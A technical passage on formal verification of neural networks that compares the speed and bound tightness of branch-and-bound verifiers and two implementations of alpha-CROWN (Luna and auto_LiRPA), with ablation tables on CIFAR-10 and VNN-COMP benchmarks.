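Tuning can also produce a looser bound than the one it started from. For CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues saved time by optimizing the neurons of a layer in groups. On the six-layer ReLU network, the certified ℓ₂ radius was 0.6 percent smaller than CROWN's. A verifier can prevent such losses by keeping the best bounds found so far, as Luna does for its intermediate bounds.

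### Where the speed comes from

The most striking speed figures come from complete verifiers, which use branch and bound. On the Deep CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,756 ReLUs, Xu and colleagues' verifier took 81.55 seconds per property on average. BaBSR, which bounds each subproblem with an LP solver, took 2,855.2 seconds, about 35 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because BaBSR reached the one-hour limit on 54 percent of the properties, compared with 1.6 percent for the newer verifier.

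It would be wrong to credit the whole ratio to the slopes, since the newer verifier also uses a GPU and processes hundreds of subproblems at once. An ablation in the paper's appendix separates tuning from batching. All times are average seconds per property:

| Problems | BaBSR (LP) | Batching, untuned slopes | Tuned slopes, no batching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
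| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Without tuning, verification with the fast GPU-based bounds was slightly slower overall than with the LP solver, because the bounds were so loose that splitting hardly improved them. Tuning alone made the verifier 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR, and batching then made it another 2 to 9 times faster.

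Xu and colleagues' verifier was faster than BaBSR because each branch took about 5 milliseconds instead of 900, not because tuned slopes gave better bounds in each subproblem. On the easy problems, where neither verifier timed out, it used about 2,590 branches per property and BaBSR used 585. Its backward pass ignores the split constraints that an LP includes, and ten gradient steps may not be enough to find the best slopes.

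A fairer comparison is with the method of Bunel and colleagues, which solves the same kind of LP on a GPU by splitting it into layers. Combined with BaBSR's branching rule, it took 230 seconds on Deep, 2.8 times as long as tuned slopes. It took 1.4 times as long on Wide and about the same time on the hard Base problems. Much of the speed advantage of tuned slopes over BaBSR disappears when the competing method also runs on a GPU.

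Hardware doesn't fully explain the speedup, though. Xu and colleagues report that their verifier was still significantly faster than BaBSR on a single processor core. Wang and colleagues' verifier averaged 47 seconds on Deep with one core and 5.7 seconds with a GPU. They cite an average of 2,751 seconds for BaBSR on the same benchmark. Their verifier also has β and a better branching rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slopes either.

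In another ablation, Wang and colleagues tested how much joint optimization helps a verifier that already uses β. Compared with fixed intermediate bounds, it reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 seconds on Wide. On Deep it increased the average time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, although the average number of branches fell from 100 to 41. Wang and colleagues explain that Deep's properties are easy enough to verify with looser bounds that are faster to compute. Joint optimization did not change the share of timeouts on any of the three networks.

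### Two implementations of the same method

LeCates and Wu recently compared two implementations of α-CROWN, their C++ program Luna and the Python library auto_LiRPA. They ran both on 11 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 iterations and a learning rate of 0.5. They measured the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on the outputs, where smaller is better.

On a GPU, both tools finished every instance. Their widths agreed to the printed precision on four benchmarks, while Luna's were smaller on six and larger on one. The differences were below 4 percent except on linearizenn, a set of networks that approximate controllers, where the average width was 43.44 for Luna and 48.35 for auto_LiRPA.

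LeCates and Wu see the effect of the search most clearly on some properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Where the bounds are less than about 1 apart, the two tools' results scatter. LeCates and Wu attribute the scatter to a flat objective, on which minor differences in implementation lead the tools to different local optima.

Different default settings may also explain part of the difference. Apart from the number of iterations and the learning rate, each tool ran in its default configuration. Luna optimizes the intermediate bounds jointly, whereas auto_LiRPA's documented default keeps them fixed. If that default applied in these runs, the tools were maximizing different functions, and Luna could have produced tighter bounds even with an equally good search.

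Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times faster than auto_LiRPA on the GPU, but part of this is start-up time. On tiny networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds in total and auto_LiRPA took about 4.8. Start-up time accounts for nearly all of the difference on small CPU benchmarks such as safenlp, where Luna averaged 0.47 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 5.10. On the larger cifar100 networks, the difference comes from the analysis itself. Luna took 13 seconds on the GPU and auto_LiRPA took 25, and both had an average width of 4.23.

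The comparison doesn't include an LP solver. Both tools start from CROWN-type slopes and take the same number of steps, so their agreement doesn't show that either is close to the LP value.
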